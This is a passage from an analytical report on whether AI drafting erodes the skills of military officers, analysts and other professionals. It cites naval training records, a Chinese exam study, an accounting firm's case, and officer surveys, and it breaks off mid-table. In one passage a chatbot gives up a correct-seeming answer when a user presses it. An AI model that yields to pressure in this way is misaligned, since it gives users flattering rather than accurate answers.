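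Twenty ships had at least one officer who caused significant concern, and eight of those also had one who caused none. Officers on the same ship can evidently learn very different amounts from their time aboard. One reason may be that the Navy had been taking in more ensigns than its ships had places for, so they competed for time on the bridge. GAO heard the same complaint in 17 of the 24 group discussions with officers covered in its 2019 report. In one group, officers said they had qualified without ever standing a watch at sea.

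Unlike the officers who trained from discs, these ensigns were short of practice, because they had to share it with other ensigns. A model that writes most of the summaries would have a similar effect on a reviewer. The qualification did not reveal the shortage, because each commanding officer decided who was ready without a common standard.

Results from the Navy's new courses complicate the case for learning on the job. In 2018 the school tested a four-week classroom and simulator course on 18 officers who had never been to sea. On the same check, some of them outperformed qualified officers with more than a year aboard ship. The Navy also says that officers on its littoral combat ships, who train mostly in simulators ashore, have in many cases proved better ship drivers than their peers, including at sea.

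Both claims come from the organisation that runs the training. Students fresh from a simulator course have an advantage in a simulator test, and the Navy may have picked stronger officers for the littoral ships. One of those ships also struck a merchant vessel while leaving a pier in Montreal in 2019. But if the results hold, new officers can learn a lot without doing the real job, provided somebody arranges the practice. The ensigns in the simulator repeatedly steered the ship themselves while an instructor watched. They had more unaided practice than many of the officers at sea, so their success is evidence against leaving training to chance, not evidence that practice is unnecessary.

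In 2019 the school tested another 38 officers, who had joined before the Navy improved its courses. They did no better than the officers tested in 2018. Navy officials said the only change for them was a greater awareness of the importance of safe ship driving. Motivation had helped in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, which people already knew enough to solve. These officers were presumably motivated to avoid collisions, but that didn't make up for the skills they lacked. The sample is small, but it suggests that telling captains to be careful with AI drafts would have limited effect on errors that only knowledge can catch.

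By then the Navy was planning to triple the required hours of early ship-driving training, from 174 before the collisions to 535 in 2021. The new courses and simulator centres would cost more than $467 million through 2025. At $50 million a year, the discs had saved less than $400 million by the time the Navy dropped them. The two sums are not directly comparable, because the new spending addresses more than any harm the discs may have done. The Navy could count its savings from the discs within a year, but senior officials told GAO that it could take 16 years or more to learn whether the new training produces better commanding officers.

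### Rare failures and slow feedback

Like reviewers, pilots and naval officers need some of their skills very rarely. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on how people retain skills, notes that soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real. A reviewer of AI drafts could be in a similar position. If a model fabricates something in one draft out of 100 and a captain reviews five drafts a week, the captain will receive a fabrication about every 20 weeks. That is longer than the four months after which the pilots of 1971 had lost much of their ability to recognise that something was wrong. Unlike those pilots, who did nothing in the meantime, the captain would keep reading drafts.

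Pilots get clearer feedback on their mistakes than reviewers do. A pilot who followed the slow altimeter set off an alarm after drifting 300 feet, and one who let the speed fall felt the controls shake. Rusty pilots can discover the problem in a single session and start to correct it. Suppose the captain approves the garrison sentence and the commander sends a patrol to look for the engineers' trucks. If the patrol finds nothing, the trucks may have moved, the patrol may have gone to the wrong wood, or the unit may never have existed. The captain learns little and may go on approving such sentences. The aviation record could therefore understate how far a reviewer's skill might slip before anyone noticed.

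However, some of the failures in the simulators came from thinking too slowly, which matters less for reviewers because they have more time than a pilot near a stall.

Even at sea, officers get quick feedback only on their worst mistakes. An officer who gives way to the wrong ship in open water with little traffic will usually face no consequences. The 29 officers who caused significant concern in 2018 had all satisfied a commanding officer, who had either watched them work or relied on another commander's word. Their weaknesses came to light only when independent examiners tested them in a staged emergency.

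## Long-run records from schools and an accounting firm

Offices rarely run independent tests like the Navy's, but schools do so regularly. In one county in central China, secondary students sit closed-book exams every month. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, a working paper by Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), used 30 months of results to examine what happened when students started using AI. Their homework improved, but their exam scores fell. An accounting firm in northern Europe discovered a similar gap between output and skill only after it switched off its software.

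### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

The study covers 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90 percent of the county's secondary students. Almost none used generative AI in September 2022, and about 80 percent did by June 2025. Those who did mostly used general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. Six to ten months after starting, they scored 18 percent higher on homework and spent about 45 minutes on each assignment instead of 64, but their monthly exam scores were 20 percent lower.

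That fall equals 1.4 standard deviations, which the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* calls extraordinarily large for education research. The figure is so large partly because it is based on each student's average over seven to nine subjects, which varies less than a score in one subject. In mathematics alone, the fall was 0.84 standard deviations.

The students started using AI in different months, which economists call staggered adoption. Suppose one student starts in October 2024. Between September and the following April, that student's exam average falls from 100 to 81, while the average among students who never use AI rises from 100 to 101. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, a loss of 20 points. Strömberg and colleagues made this comparison for every starting month and averaged the results. A hard exam in any month should affect both groups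 equally, so it should not change the estimate.

The estimate is valid only if the students who took up AI would otherwise have kept pace with the others. Before those students started using it, the two groups' scores differed by only about 0.2 percent and moved together. That makes a decline already under way unlikely, but something else could have happened to a student in the same month that he or she started using AI. The World Bank suggests that a parent might have left to work elsewhere, which could push a child towards AI and also lower the child's marks.

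Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students without AI had a fall of 20 percent over six months. Most of the students struck by family troubles in 2022 and 2023 would not have been using AI, so if such troubles often caused falls this large, many more than five students without AI would have had one. This is a good answer to the idea that family troubles explain most of the effect.

The starting dates are a bigger worry. Students reported them in June 2025, after teachers had told them to look up when they registered. The largest losses, around 25 percent after five months, were among students who said they had started in autumn 2022. ChatGPT did not come out until 30 November that year, China blocked it, and Doubao followed only in August 2023, so it is unclear which chatbot these students could have used for homework in October 2022. If they started later, their scores should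 not have fallen so soon.

Few students gave such early dates, so they barely affect the main estimate, but the entrance exam results depend on them. Strömberg and colleagues report falls of 24 percent on the high-school entrance exam and 18 percent on the college one, but only for students who said they had been using AI for at least two years, since June 2023 or earlier. Across all AI users, the fall was about 7 percent on both exams.

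The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, partly because Bastani's randomised trial also found a loss in mathematics. The monthly exams cover recently taught material, so a low score mostly means that a student failed to learn it rather than forgot it. The exam results are therefore one of the few long records of something like never-skilling.

After more than five months with AI, 81 percent of users finished their homework in under 50 minutes, faster than almost anyone without AI. Users who still took 50 to 65 minutes had ordinary scores before AI, and they did about as well on exams as non-users who took equally long. This fits the idea that AI does harm when it replaces the work, although these students may also have had stricter parents. A lieutenant who used the time AI saved to plot the reports might do as well as they did.

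The students also had 35 hours of lessons a week. A lieutenant has no daily lessons, so losing practice at work could matter more.

Better homework hid the problem. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with the highest scores tended to do worse on exams. Most teachers saw results in only one subject, where a 20 percent fall is not very unusual. By June 2024, AI had lowered the county's average by only about 3.4 percent, because few students had started using it.

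### Calculators and other earlier tools

People were often wrong when they expected earlier tools to ruin skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of calculators in schools, one of 79 studies by Hembree and Dessart (1986) and one of 54 by Ellington (2003). Both found that pupils' mathematical skills generally did not suffer, and often improved.

Hembree and Dessart found an exception in fourth grade, when pupils are about nine or ten. Sustained calculator use appeared to hold back the basic skills of average pupils. Ellington found that pupils' skills improved when they could use calculators in tests as well as in lessons. When they were tested without calculators, the results were mixed, though Ellington found no harm. Only the tests without calculators measured unaided skill, so these studies are better evidence that calculators did no damage than that they made pupils more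 skilled.

Hembree and Dessart's reassuring result also applies to pupils who used calculators alongside traditional teaching, which presumably included plenty of arithmetic by hand. Their situation is similar to that of a brigade that still drafts some summaries by hand, but not to that of one that lets a model write them all.

Studies of other tools have had mixed results. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. But cognitive decline may also lead people to stop using computers. Another study found that habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and that it declined faster over three years.

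### Arithmetic and composition

A common reply is that pupils who use a calculator still do the thinking, whereas a language model composes the argument for them. Margondai and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis with limited support. The Chinese results allow a rough test because, if the hypothesis is right, students should lose most in the subjects where they write most.

| Subject | Students using AI for it | Change in exam score |
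|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66% | −22% |
| English | 55% | −17% |
| Chinese | 30–40% | −9% |
| Social sciences | 30–40% | −27% |

Scores fell least in Chinese, although it presumably involves more composition than mathematics does. Perhaps students get enough practice in their own language outside homework. Low use of AI does not explain the smaller drop, since students used it about as rarely in the social sciences, where scores fell most.

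The social science figure is also odd because at most about half of the AI users used AI for those subjects. If those students accounted for the whole drop, they would have lost more than half of an average score, which is hard to believe. Either using AI in some subjects made students study less in others, or something besides AI lowered their scores.

The essay experiment by Contractor and Reyes also counts against the simple version of the reply, because the students learned more with a chatbot that could have written the whole essay.

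Calculators did little harm in mathematics, but scores there fell sharply after the Chinese students took up chatbots. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to divide by what, while a chatbot can return the whole solution. The harm may depend on how much of the problem the tool leaves for the person to solve, regardless of whether the tool does arithmetic or writes prose. Software that measures the road from the enemy's garrison is like a calculator, because the lieutenant still has to think of asking about the distance, which isn't necessary when a model drafts the summary.

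### An accounting firm and its software

If that distinction is right, software that mainly calculates could also erode skill, provided it takes over a whole task. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case at a firm with nearly 1,000 employees. One of its units kept accounts for other companies, including records of fixed assets such as buildings, cars and machinery. These assets lose value over time, and the country's tax rules count the loss differently from its accounting rules, so an accountant has to track the difference for years. Mistakes are hard to trace later.

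In 2008 the firm bought software for this work. Accountants entered each asset's cost and the method to use, and the software calculated the rest. It also produced a report laid out like the official tax form and suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask. Sue, an accountant with long experience of fixed assets, recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

In 2015 managers decided to replace it with a general accounting system because they wanted all functions on one platform. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. The employee responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge up to date left soon afterwards.

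Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounting and tax figures. The old software had recorded them automatically, and the accountants had not known that it did or that this was necessary. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's maker to correct the reports.

The head of the unit, who knew the subject well, asked an accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from. The accountant said they came from the software's report. A lieutenant who could explain the 48 hours only by pointing to the model's draft would be giving the same kind of answer.

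The accountants rebuilt their skills by studying old client files, working out from spreadsheets how the software had reached its figures, and reading the tax law. The firm also ran workshops and made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

A brigade might find relearning harder than the accounting firm did. The accountants could learn from old reports that were almost certainly correct, from written rules, and from colleagues who still understood the work. Lieutenants who tried to relearn what they needed to know about the enemy from two years of AI-drafted summaries would also learn the fabrications that nobody had caught.

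### How staff and managers overlooked the loss

The accountants remained responsible for the reports, and the firm had sensible safeguards. The software included explanations of its calculations, and one accountant attended the maker's training courses and taught the others. But the accountants rarely opened the explanations, because the results were always right. Amy, who had joined at about the time the software arrived, often stopped listening during the internal training, since the software already had the rules built in. Her colleague Mary pasted the software's suggested answers into replies to the tax office.

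Amy and Mary had handled ordinary cases before but had never mastered the finer points, so the firm had some never-skilling as well as deskilling. While the software was running, its reports looked equally good no matter who submitted them.

Managers saw the work get done faster and with fewer errors. The tax office also asked fewer questions, so accountants lost a regular occasion to explain their figures. Nobody tested what the accountants could do on their own. The firm encouraged most of them to attend outside courses but did not require it, and having one designated expert made the knowledge seem safe. An S-2 who relied on a single analyst to stay in practice would run the same risk of losing the skill, because the personnel branch could post that analyst elsewhere.

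Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe two vicious circles. In one, accountants who trust the software pay less attention and lose skill, so they find the work harder to do without it and rely on it more. In the other, managers see good results and decide they need not enforce training, so skills decline further. Both can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest, and at each point the people involved could see that the work was going well.

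### What a single case can prove

This one firm shows that professional responsibility, available explanations and optional training do not always keep people competent, but it cannot show how often those safeguards fail. The researchers found the problem by chance while studying automation more generally, and they would have had less to report if the firm's accountants had kept their skills. Their earlier paper, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), describes the same firm, so the two papers are evidence of one case.

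The researchers interviewed 16 people, but only four had lost skills themselves. Those four described the loss from memory, and nobody had measured their skills before or after. A badly planned changeover, in which managers did not realise how much the old software did, may have caused some of the trouble. But competent accountants should have known that the missing step was necessary, so poor planning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

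The case is less informative about whether people without the skill miss errors, because the software apparently made none. The loss of skill did the firm little harm until managers withdrew the software, and a firm that kept the software might never have noticed a problem. Reviewers of a language model's drafts, however, need their skill while the model is still in use.

The software's good record is based partly on reports from accountants who had stopped checking it. The tax office would probably have caught serious mistakes, though, and if the software had begun to miscalculate in 2014, the office might well have noticed before the accountants did.

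## Surveys and professional testimony from armed forces and intelligence agencies

Officers and analysts who draft with AI may be poor judges of what they are failing to learn, because they still have the software. The accountants discovered what they had forgotten only after their managers switched theirs off. Officers and analysts can still report how they use AI, which helps show whether its drafts are replacing unaided practice. Armed forces have published little such data, but officers, instructors and former officials have published plenty of opinion. These commentators disagree mainly about how much routine drafting teaches and whether staff would spend the time they save on better practice.

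### Surveys of cadets, students and teachers

In *Integration Of Generative Artificial Intelligence In Military Training*, Martins (2026) asked first-year cadets at the Portuguese Military Academy what they thought of generative AI as a classroom tool. The cadets came from the army's officer courses and from the National Republican Guard, a police force with military status. On the whole they favoured using AI in class, particularly for brainstorming and active learning. Martins adds that this would help only if AI did not replace teaching or weaken the cadets' ability to think for themselves. The academy is at an early stage, having adopted a permanent directive on students' use of AI in December 2025.

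The cadets' approval suggests they would accept AI in lessons, but not that they would learn from it. The Turkish students who did worse on exams after using GPT Base did not think they had learned any less. First-year cadets have written few estimates, if any, so they can't compare learning to write one with AI and without it. Their inexperience makes them a good group to follow. If the academy tested the same cadets without AI every year, it would have the kind of record that armed forces lack.

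Teaching and Learning with AI Conference's *AI in Military Education* (2026) describes a 2025 survey of AI habits and attitudes among students, faculty, staff and leaders at the US Naval War College, which teaches mid-career and senior officers. The survey used questions from civilian surveys so that the answers could be compared directly. The comparison could help show how far experiments on undergraduates apply to officers. If officers mostly ask chatbots to explain things, the Middlebury students who did the same are a better guide to them than the Turkish students who copied solutions.

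Other surveys treat AI mainly as a way to cheat. The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, asked its teachers 32 questions for *Faculty Survey on the Use and Misuse of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GAI)* (2025). The committee responsible for the survey was set up to look into plagiarism. Teachers can report suspected cheating, but their answers don't show what happens to students who use AI with permission, as a lieutenant on GenAI.mil does.

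War on the Rocks, a military affairs site, published an instructor's estimate of how common AI use is among officers in school. After asking many dozens of students, the instructor believed that well over half were using AI "at some rudimentary level". This was an impression rather than a count, and the spread of GenAI.mil has probably made it out of date.

### Planning exercises at the Marine Corps staff college

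The most informative military data come from the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, where students practise planning operations in teams. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes a trial in the 2024–25 academic year, when the college gave a small number of students a language model in four of its five planning exercises. Chapa, who taught at the college, and Cantu, a student there, relied on participant surveys and the vendor's records of how often people used the tool. They report the patterns without figures.

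Students used the model most in mission analysis, an early step in which a team works out what its orders require and what it knows about the situation. They used it less to develop and compare courses of action. Those who kept using it in these later steps reported better answers, but they may already have been the more skilled or enthusiastic users.

Much of an estimate comes from mission analysis. If a model did that step, people would miss the practice that a reviewer probably needs most. Chapa and Cantu describe a milder use, in which students used the tool to widen their range of ideas before the team sorted them. Chapa and Cantu didn't test what anyone had learned, so it is unclear whether the model replaced thinking or prompted more of it.

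Students also used the model more when they were working outside their own field. An Army artillery officer was much more eager to consult it when an exercise made him a logistics or information planner. In the final and largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialty and felt little need for it. When they did consult it, they often found the answers repeated what they already knew.

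These officers were not handing over the work they knew best, which is reassuring about deskilling. Fabrications are more of a concern, because people were most likely to ask for help where they were least able to tell whether the answer was true. The students knew that language models fabricate, and the artillery officer had a sensible reason for using one anyway, since it would probably be better at the basics of an unfamiliar field than at the advanced parts of his own. But the claim that a truck column drove 340 kilometres overnight is about the basics of moving supplies, and an artillery officer new to logistics might well accept it.

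The models of 2024–25 were also much weaker than those of late 2026. Experts who found the models' answers redundant then might find them useful now, and could start handing over work in their own specialty too.

Chapa and Cantu found that students with a question usually asked one another rather than the model, which counts against the claim that AI drafts displace practice. Many students were also frustrated with the model because they had little experience writing prompts and couldn't get useful results. Chapa and Cantu treat both findings as obstacles to adoption, but both may have helped the students learn, since they kept arguing about the plan among themselves. This may not apply to a lieutenant writing a summary alone, with nobody to argue with.

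Chapa and Cantu want teams to use AI more. They recommend prepared prompts, coaching, and fixed points in the planning process where members compare their own analysis with the model's. Because members must do their own analysis first, these comparisons would preserve more practice than asking the model for an analysis.

### Civilian self-reports on checking AI's work

Two civilian studies asked people more directly about thinking and checking. Just Security's *AI's Hidden National Security Cost* summarises one of them, a study of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues (2025). When using generative AI, the workers put less of their effort into gathering information and solving problems, and more into verifying the AI's output, fitting it into their work and steering it. They also found it harder to recognise when a task needed critical thinking, especially if the task seemed unimportant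 or they trusted the AI.

Lee and colleagues argue that saving critical thinking for important tasks can be risky, because people would then get too little practice at it. Writing a brigade's summaries during a quiet month might look unimportant, but it prepares a lieutenant for the night when the bridging trucks arrive. The shift towards verifying could also be good preparation, since lieutenants who seriously checked AI drafts would start practising the captain's job of reviewing years early. Self-reports can't show which effect is larger, because people who say they are verifying may be doing little more than reading.

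Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and academic staff at a German university in three waves over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Daily AI use rose from 11 of 21 people in the first wave to 22 of 23 in the last. In the last wave, 17 people used AI for difficult problems, 13 for simple ones and 11 for complex ones. They report that people became less confident that they could verify answers to the harder problems, with confidence at 68.1 percent in the last wave.

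If that decline is real, it is likely to weaken reviewing, because in Trattner's model people who doubt themselves check less, even though those who doubt the assistant check more. But the study is weak evidence of a decline. People joined and dropped out between waves, so the last group may have been made up of less confident people than the first. The study also had no comparison group working without AI, and Hümmer and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions.

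They also gave participants four mathematics problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with several constraints, and report that accuracy fell from 95.2 to 81.0, 66.7 and 47.8 percent as the problems got harder. Accuracy would probably fall like this with or without AI. The first three percentages match 20, 17 and 14 correct answers from 21 people, but the last matches 11 from 23, so they may come from different waves. The more useful result is that participants overestimated their accuracy on the hardest problem by 34.6 percentage points. This resembles the overconfidence Shaw and Nave found among people who could consult a chatbot.

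### Why some officers and officials expect a loss of judgment

In intelligence agencies, the loss of conversation with mentors may be a stronger reason for worry than the loss of writing. A junior analyst usually discusses and revises an assessment with a mentor before publication. The mentor asks what else could explain the reports, and the analyst learns to ask the same question. An analyst with a language model can get a second interpretation in seconds without bothering a busy colleague. The draft then reaches the mentor looking finished, which leaves less to discuss and hides what the analyst doesn't understand.

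If this is right, lieutenants who got their corrections from the model could lose the benefit of drafting even if they still wrote every word themselves. It also means a captain could preserve much of the benefit by asking whoever wrote the draft about the 48 hours. No one seems to have counted how often mentors and juniors talk about drafts, before or after AI. The Marine students kept consulting one another, which is a small piece of evidence that such conversations can survive.

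*The Risks of Developing an Artificial Naval Mind* (Armstrong, 2026), an article by a US Navy captain in the Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, gives the fullest version of the argument about knowledge. Armstrong starts from Chi and Wylie's ICAP framework, in which a student who researches a question and builds an argument is learning in the two most effective ways, interactive and constructive. Armstrong argues that AI pushes students almost entirely into passive learning, so they remember less about the subject, become worse at recognising false or superficial information, and trust the AI without seeing what is wrong with its output. These steps closely match the first three claims of the four-link argument.

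Armstrong's claim that AI makes students almost entirely passive is too strong, because many of the Middlebury students used it mainly to ask for explanations. Armstrong also counts reading sources as interactive, but Chi and Wylie's examples of interactive learning involve a partner. By that standard, a student who argued with a chatbot about the sources might be closer to interactive learning than one who read them alone.

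The main study Armstrong describes is the MIT essay experiment, in which few of the people who used a language model could quote from the essay they had just submitted. Armstrong also writes that the brain "stayed degraded" after people stopped using AI. The experiment can't establish lasting damage, because it measured connections between brain regions only while people wrote a particular kind of essay. According to flyingpenguin's *AI Use Turns You Into “a very stupid man”*, a blog post on the coverage, Kosmyna told reporters that the study had found no evidence of "brain rot" and asked journalists not to write about brain damage. The results on generation and retrieval support the case for practice much better than Armstrong's claim does.

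In a Just Security essay, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense describes having up to 13 meetings between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and often reading the papers for a meeting while walking to it. Unable to check the sources on the way, the official relied on current knowledge of the office's priorities and about 25 years of experience. This is good testimony that knowledge matters when there is no time to check, and it also shows how much a senior reader depends on whoever reviewed the paper beforehand.

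The essay is more careful than Armstrong's about individual studies. It describes the MIT experiment as controversial and reports only that AI "might" deskill endoscopists, but then treats the studies as showing that research and analytical skills are weakening. Lee's participants described their own thinking, and the Polish doctors were looking for polyps, so neither study measured whether anyone had become a worse analyst.

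Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue from military theory instead. Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, used the term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to grasp a whole situation at a glance. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat hold that this ability develops through practice and needs continuing experience, and that AI erodes it, partly through automation bias. They also warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same models and so stops noticing what those models miss. In the invented brigade, a captain who had learned about enemy logistics from the model that wrote the summary might find the garrison sentence plausible for the same reason the model produced it.

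The point about monoculture is a useful addition because it suggests that reviewers need knowledge from somewhere other than the AI, not just more of it. The argument about *coup d'œil* applies less directly because it concerns commanders making rapid decisions, while a reviewer usually has at least some time to look things up.

An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, predicts slow intellectual atrophy rather than sudden disaster. As staff let AI frame problems and structure arguments, their work changes from thinking to supervising outputs. Emelia Probasco of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, discusses AI's effect on military judgment in a Foreign Affairs article that CSET lists as *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026).

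People in several countries and services share this worry, which makes it more credible as a description of what drafting taught them but is weaker evidence that AI will do harm. Armstrong and the former official both cite the MIT experiment, so their agreement rests partly on the same study. Both also learned their work before language models existed and can't know how they would have developed if they had used them.

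### Why others want wider use

Canter, who has been an action officer at the White House, at the Pentagon and in the intelligence community, thinks national security agencies have automated far too little. Action officers still make charts, write papers, give briefings and coordinate between offices much as they did in 1956. Canter thinks automating much of this work would improve decisions as well as efficiency.

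Like the other side, Canter fears that an agency that automates too much will let its staff's critical thinking atrophy and lose track of who is accountable for a decision. Another shared fear is that teams that depend on one another will work at very different speeds if only some offices automate. Canter therefore thinks agencies should ask where to automate rather than whether to.

Canter's five stages of staff work suggest which tasks an agency could automate with little harm to its future reviewers' expertise. The first, second and fifth stages (recording a requirement, assigning it and following it through) take a lot of effort but mostly teach people how the bureaucracy works. Action officers learn the subject in the third and fourth, when they analyse the problem and work out what the paper should recommend. Language models are most impressive at those two stages, so staff will be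 most tempted to use them there.

SCSP bases its case on how officers spend their time. Company commanders work 12 hours or more a day, much of it on administration. SCSP recommends putting the saved hours into training and warfighting, and explicitly not into making more PowerPoint slides.

SCSP also found that AI might affect combat officers more in war than in peacetime. It estimates that current AI could heavily affect 25 percent of an infantry officer's work in garrison and 33 percent in war, partly because getting information and analysing data become more important in combat. The importance of analysing data rises from 1.55 to 3.43 on SCSP's scale. These figures are very rough, because they come from 11 infantry officers who answered about peacetime and eight who answered about war, all recruited on LinkedIn. If they are even roughly right, infantry officers get little practice at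 analysis in their ordinary work, so AI can't take much of it away. They would have to learn analysis in exercises, which is an argument for SCSP's recommendation.

Teachers at military schools argue instead that students will use AI anyway and should learn to use it well. In *AI in Military Education*, Augier and Porchia accept most of the worries. They warn of never-skilling, mis-skilling and deskilling, and of officers who rely on AI for planning and so gain too little experience of ambiguity. They propose bringing AI into the classroom in ways that keep students mentally active.

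The results with GPT Tutor and the Harvard physics tutor give this some support, although both depended on help that teachers designed. Knowing about AI's weaknesses is not enough, since planted errors still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Augier and Porchia also cite a Stanford finding that language models hallucinate more than 70 percent of the time, depending on the task. That figure probably comes from tests of older models on difficult legal questions. Students who heard it without that context might be surprised by how reliable a model's summaries usually are and stop checking them.

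Other instructors want schools to go further in adopting AI. James Lacey of Marine Corps University argued in April 2025 that schools should fully embrace it, and described students who used it to write papers and to predict the questions in an oral exam. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, even schools that claim to support AI hinder its use, and teachers have a duty to familiarise officers with tools the services are adopting quickly.

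AI can also provide practice that was previously too expensive to arrange. In the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, an instructor describes how the college built an AI-enabled wargame in a little over a week, at no cost, and used it in a one-day exercise. In such a game, a lieutenant could fight the river crossing many times and see how each judgment turned out, which is rarely possible when writing real summaries. The Army's account is promotional, though, and the game would teach false lessons if enemy trucks moved at impossible speeds.

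### Woessner's middle way

In *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom*, Woessner (2025), a dean at National Defense University and an AI enthusiast, replies to Lacey that banning AI is unrealistic but unrestricted use would be dangerous. Woessner argues that the two of them can use AI well only because they bring decades of knowledge to it, and that students should therefore learn to work with AI and also show that they can read, write, research and reason without it. Martins describes a similar position in work by Kelly and Smith on officers' education, which would allow AI where it complements students' thinking and restrict it where it analyses data and develops arguments for them.

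Woessner proposes a series of checks through the year without AI, including handwritten exams and class discussions, to give students a reason to learn. The US Army War College already holds an oral exam in front of a board of professors. Woessner has seen students fail it, though most pass. According to *Can AI Pass the US Army War College*, the exam counts for less than 10 percent of the final grade, but students find it a serious ordeal and report that preparing for it helps them connect what they learned in different courses. A small part of the grade can evidently motivate a lot of study, but most lieutenants face no comparable exam after they leave school.

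Woessner's most useful evidence comes from teaching at the War College, where students readily challenged their classmates but were oddly deferential to AI on controversial questions. Woessner suggests that AI seems balanced and knowledgeable about everything, whereas students are quick to dismiss a professor who seems biased or strays outside his or her field. This is one teacher's impression, but it fits the experiments on automation bias. It also concerns experienced officers, so a long career doesn't necessarily protect people from deferring to AI.

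Another of Woessner's examples shows how specific the necessary knowledge can be. In a long exchange about the atomic bombing of Japan, ChatGPT stated that the Geneva Convention obliged the United States to protect civilians whatever the other side did. Woessner cited articles of the convention until ChatGPT changed its answer, and takes this as a sign that students would find it hard to correct a chatbot. Woessner's account doesn't mention that the convention it quotes, the one that protects civilians, dates from 1949, four years after the bombing. An experienced scholar who was looking for errors apparently spent the exchange on how to interpret the treaty rather than on whether it was in force.

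ChatGPT's concession also proves little, because chatbots often give in when users keep pressing them, and Woessner acknowledges that some legal scholars agree with its original answer. The example supports the claim that knowledge helps reviewers catch false statements, but only if they know the subject under review. Years of writing summaries about enemy armour would not have helped a reviewer check the date of a treaty.

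### How much routine drafting teaches

Part of the disagreement arises because the two sides mean different things by drafting. Armstrong writes about students who find sources and build an argument from them, while Canter writes about charts, briefings and coordination between offices. It is possible that AI would harm the first kind of drafting and that nobody would miss doing the second.

The brigade's summary lies somewhere in between. Working out that the patrol and the drone may have seen the same vehicles taught the lieutenant something, while putting the result into the brigade's format probably taught very little after the first week. The loss from handing over drafts depends on the mix. A unit can make up for it with drills, and the number of hours it needs is roughly:

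hours of drill needed = hours of drafting handed over × share that taught something ÷ value of an hour of drill

The last term compares how much an hour of drill teaches with how much an hour of instructive drafting does. Suppose the lieutenant hands ten hours of drafting a week to AI. If 40 percent of that time was instructive and drill teaches just as well, the unit needs four hours of drill to replace it. If only 10 percent was instructive, it needs one hour. If an experienced captain runs the drill and corrects every mistake, an hour of drill might teach as much as two hours of instructive drafting, and the unit would need only two hours in the 40 percent case.

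People who favour wider use are therefore right if only a small share of the work is instructive, or if drill is good and the unit actually holds it. No one seems to have measured that share for any military document. Officers' memories are an unreliable guide to it, because people who became good at their jobs tend to credit the hardships they went through. The cadet questionnaire and the Marine trial don't help either, since neither recorded what people learned from work they did by hand.

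### What happens to the time saved

The unit also needs time for drill. If reading and correcting the model's drafts takes three of the ten hours, the lieutenant saves only seven, and four hours of drill would use more than half of them. A commander who can get a summary in a minute may ask for three a day instead of one, which would use up the rest.

The evidence from civilians is mixed. The Chinese students who took up AI saved time on homework but did worse on exams, so most of them evidently didn't use that time well. The Middlebury students with access to AI, who knew a test was coming, spent more time reading and searching and learned more.

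SCSP wants the time AI saves to go towards both training and relieving burnout among junior officers, who might then see more of their families and stay in the Army. Rest is a good use of the time, and keeping experienced officers would also help to prevent a shortage of reviewers. But a company commander who goes home two hours earlier does not practise anything in those hours, so an army that counts them as both rest and training will overestimate how much its officers are learning.

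## Training methods meant to preserve unaided skill

A unit that sets aside some of the time saved by AI drafting can have its lieutenants practise in several ways. They could attempt each summary before seeing the model's version, or get explanations from the model but no conclusions. The unit could also switch the model off for some summaries, or withhold it until a lieutenant can write a decent summary alone. Randomised experiments have tested both attempting the task first and getting explanations without conclusions, but they used questions about food. The case for switching the model off or delaying access rests mostly on analogy, simulation and expert opinion.

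### Attempting the task before seeing the AI's answer

People who have already committed to an answer can compare it with the AI's, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

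When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately found the right ingredient 8 percent of the time. Those who had to answer, wait or click before seeing it found the right ingredient 27 percent of the time. People working without AI were right 49 percent of the time on the same questions, so the added steps recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost because of the AI's mistakes.

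The obstacles made no difference to overall accuracy (57 percent correct with them and 56 percent without). People who caught more of the AI's mistakes must therefore have made slightly less use of its good suggestions. Answering first worked about as well as waiting or clicking, so the benefit may have come from the pause rather than from attempting an answer. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following wrong suggestions, so a commander who adopts one will probably get complaints.

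### Explanations without a recommendation

Buçinca and colleagues measured whether people caught errors, but Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, measured whether people learned, again using questions about meals. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. People answered one question on each fact before getting help, one with help and one afterwards. The table shows the average gain as a share of the possible improvement, so someone who started at 60 percent and gained 0.34 would reach about 74 percent.

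| What the AI provided | Gain with the AI's help | Gain afterwards | Gain afterwards if told only "right" or "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation together | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
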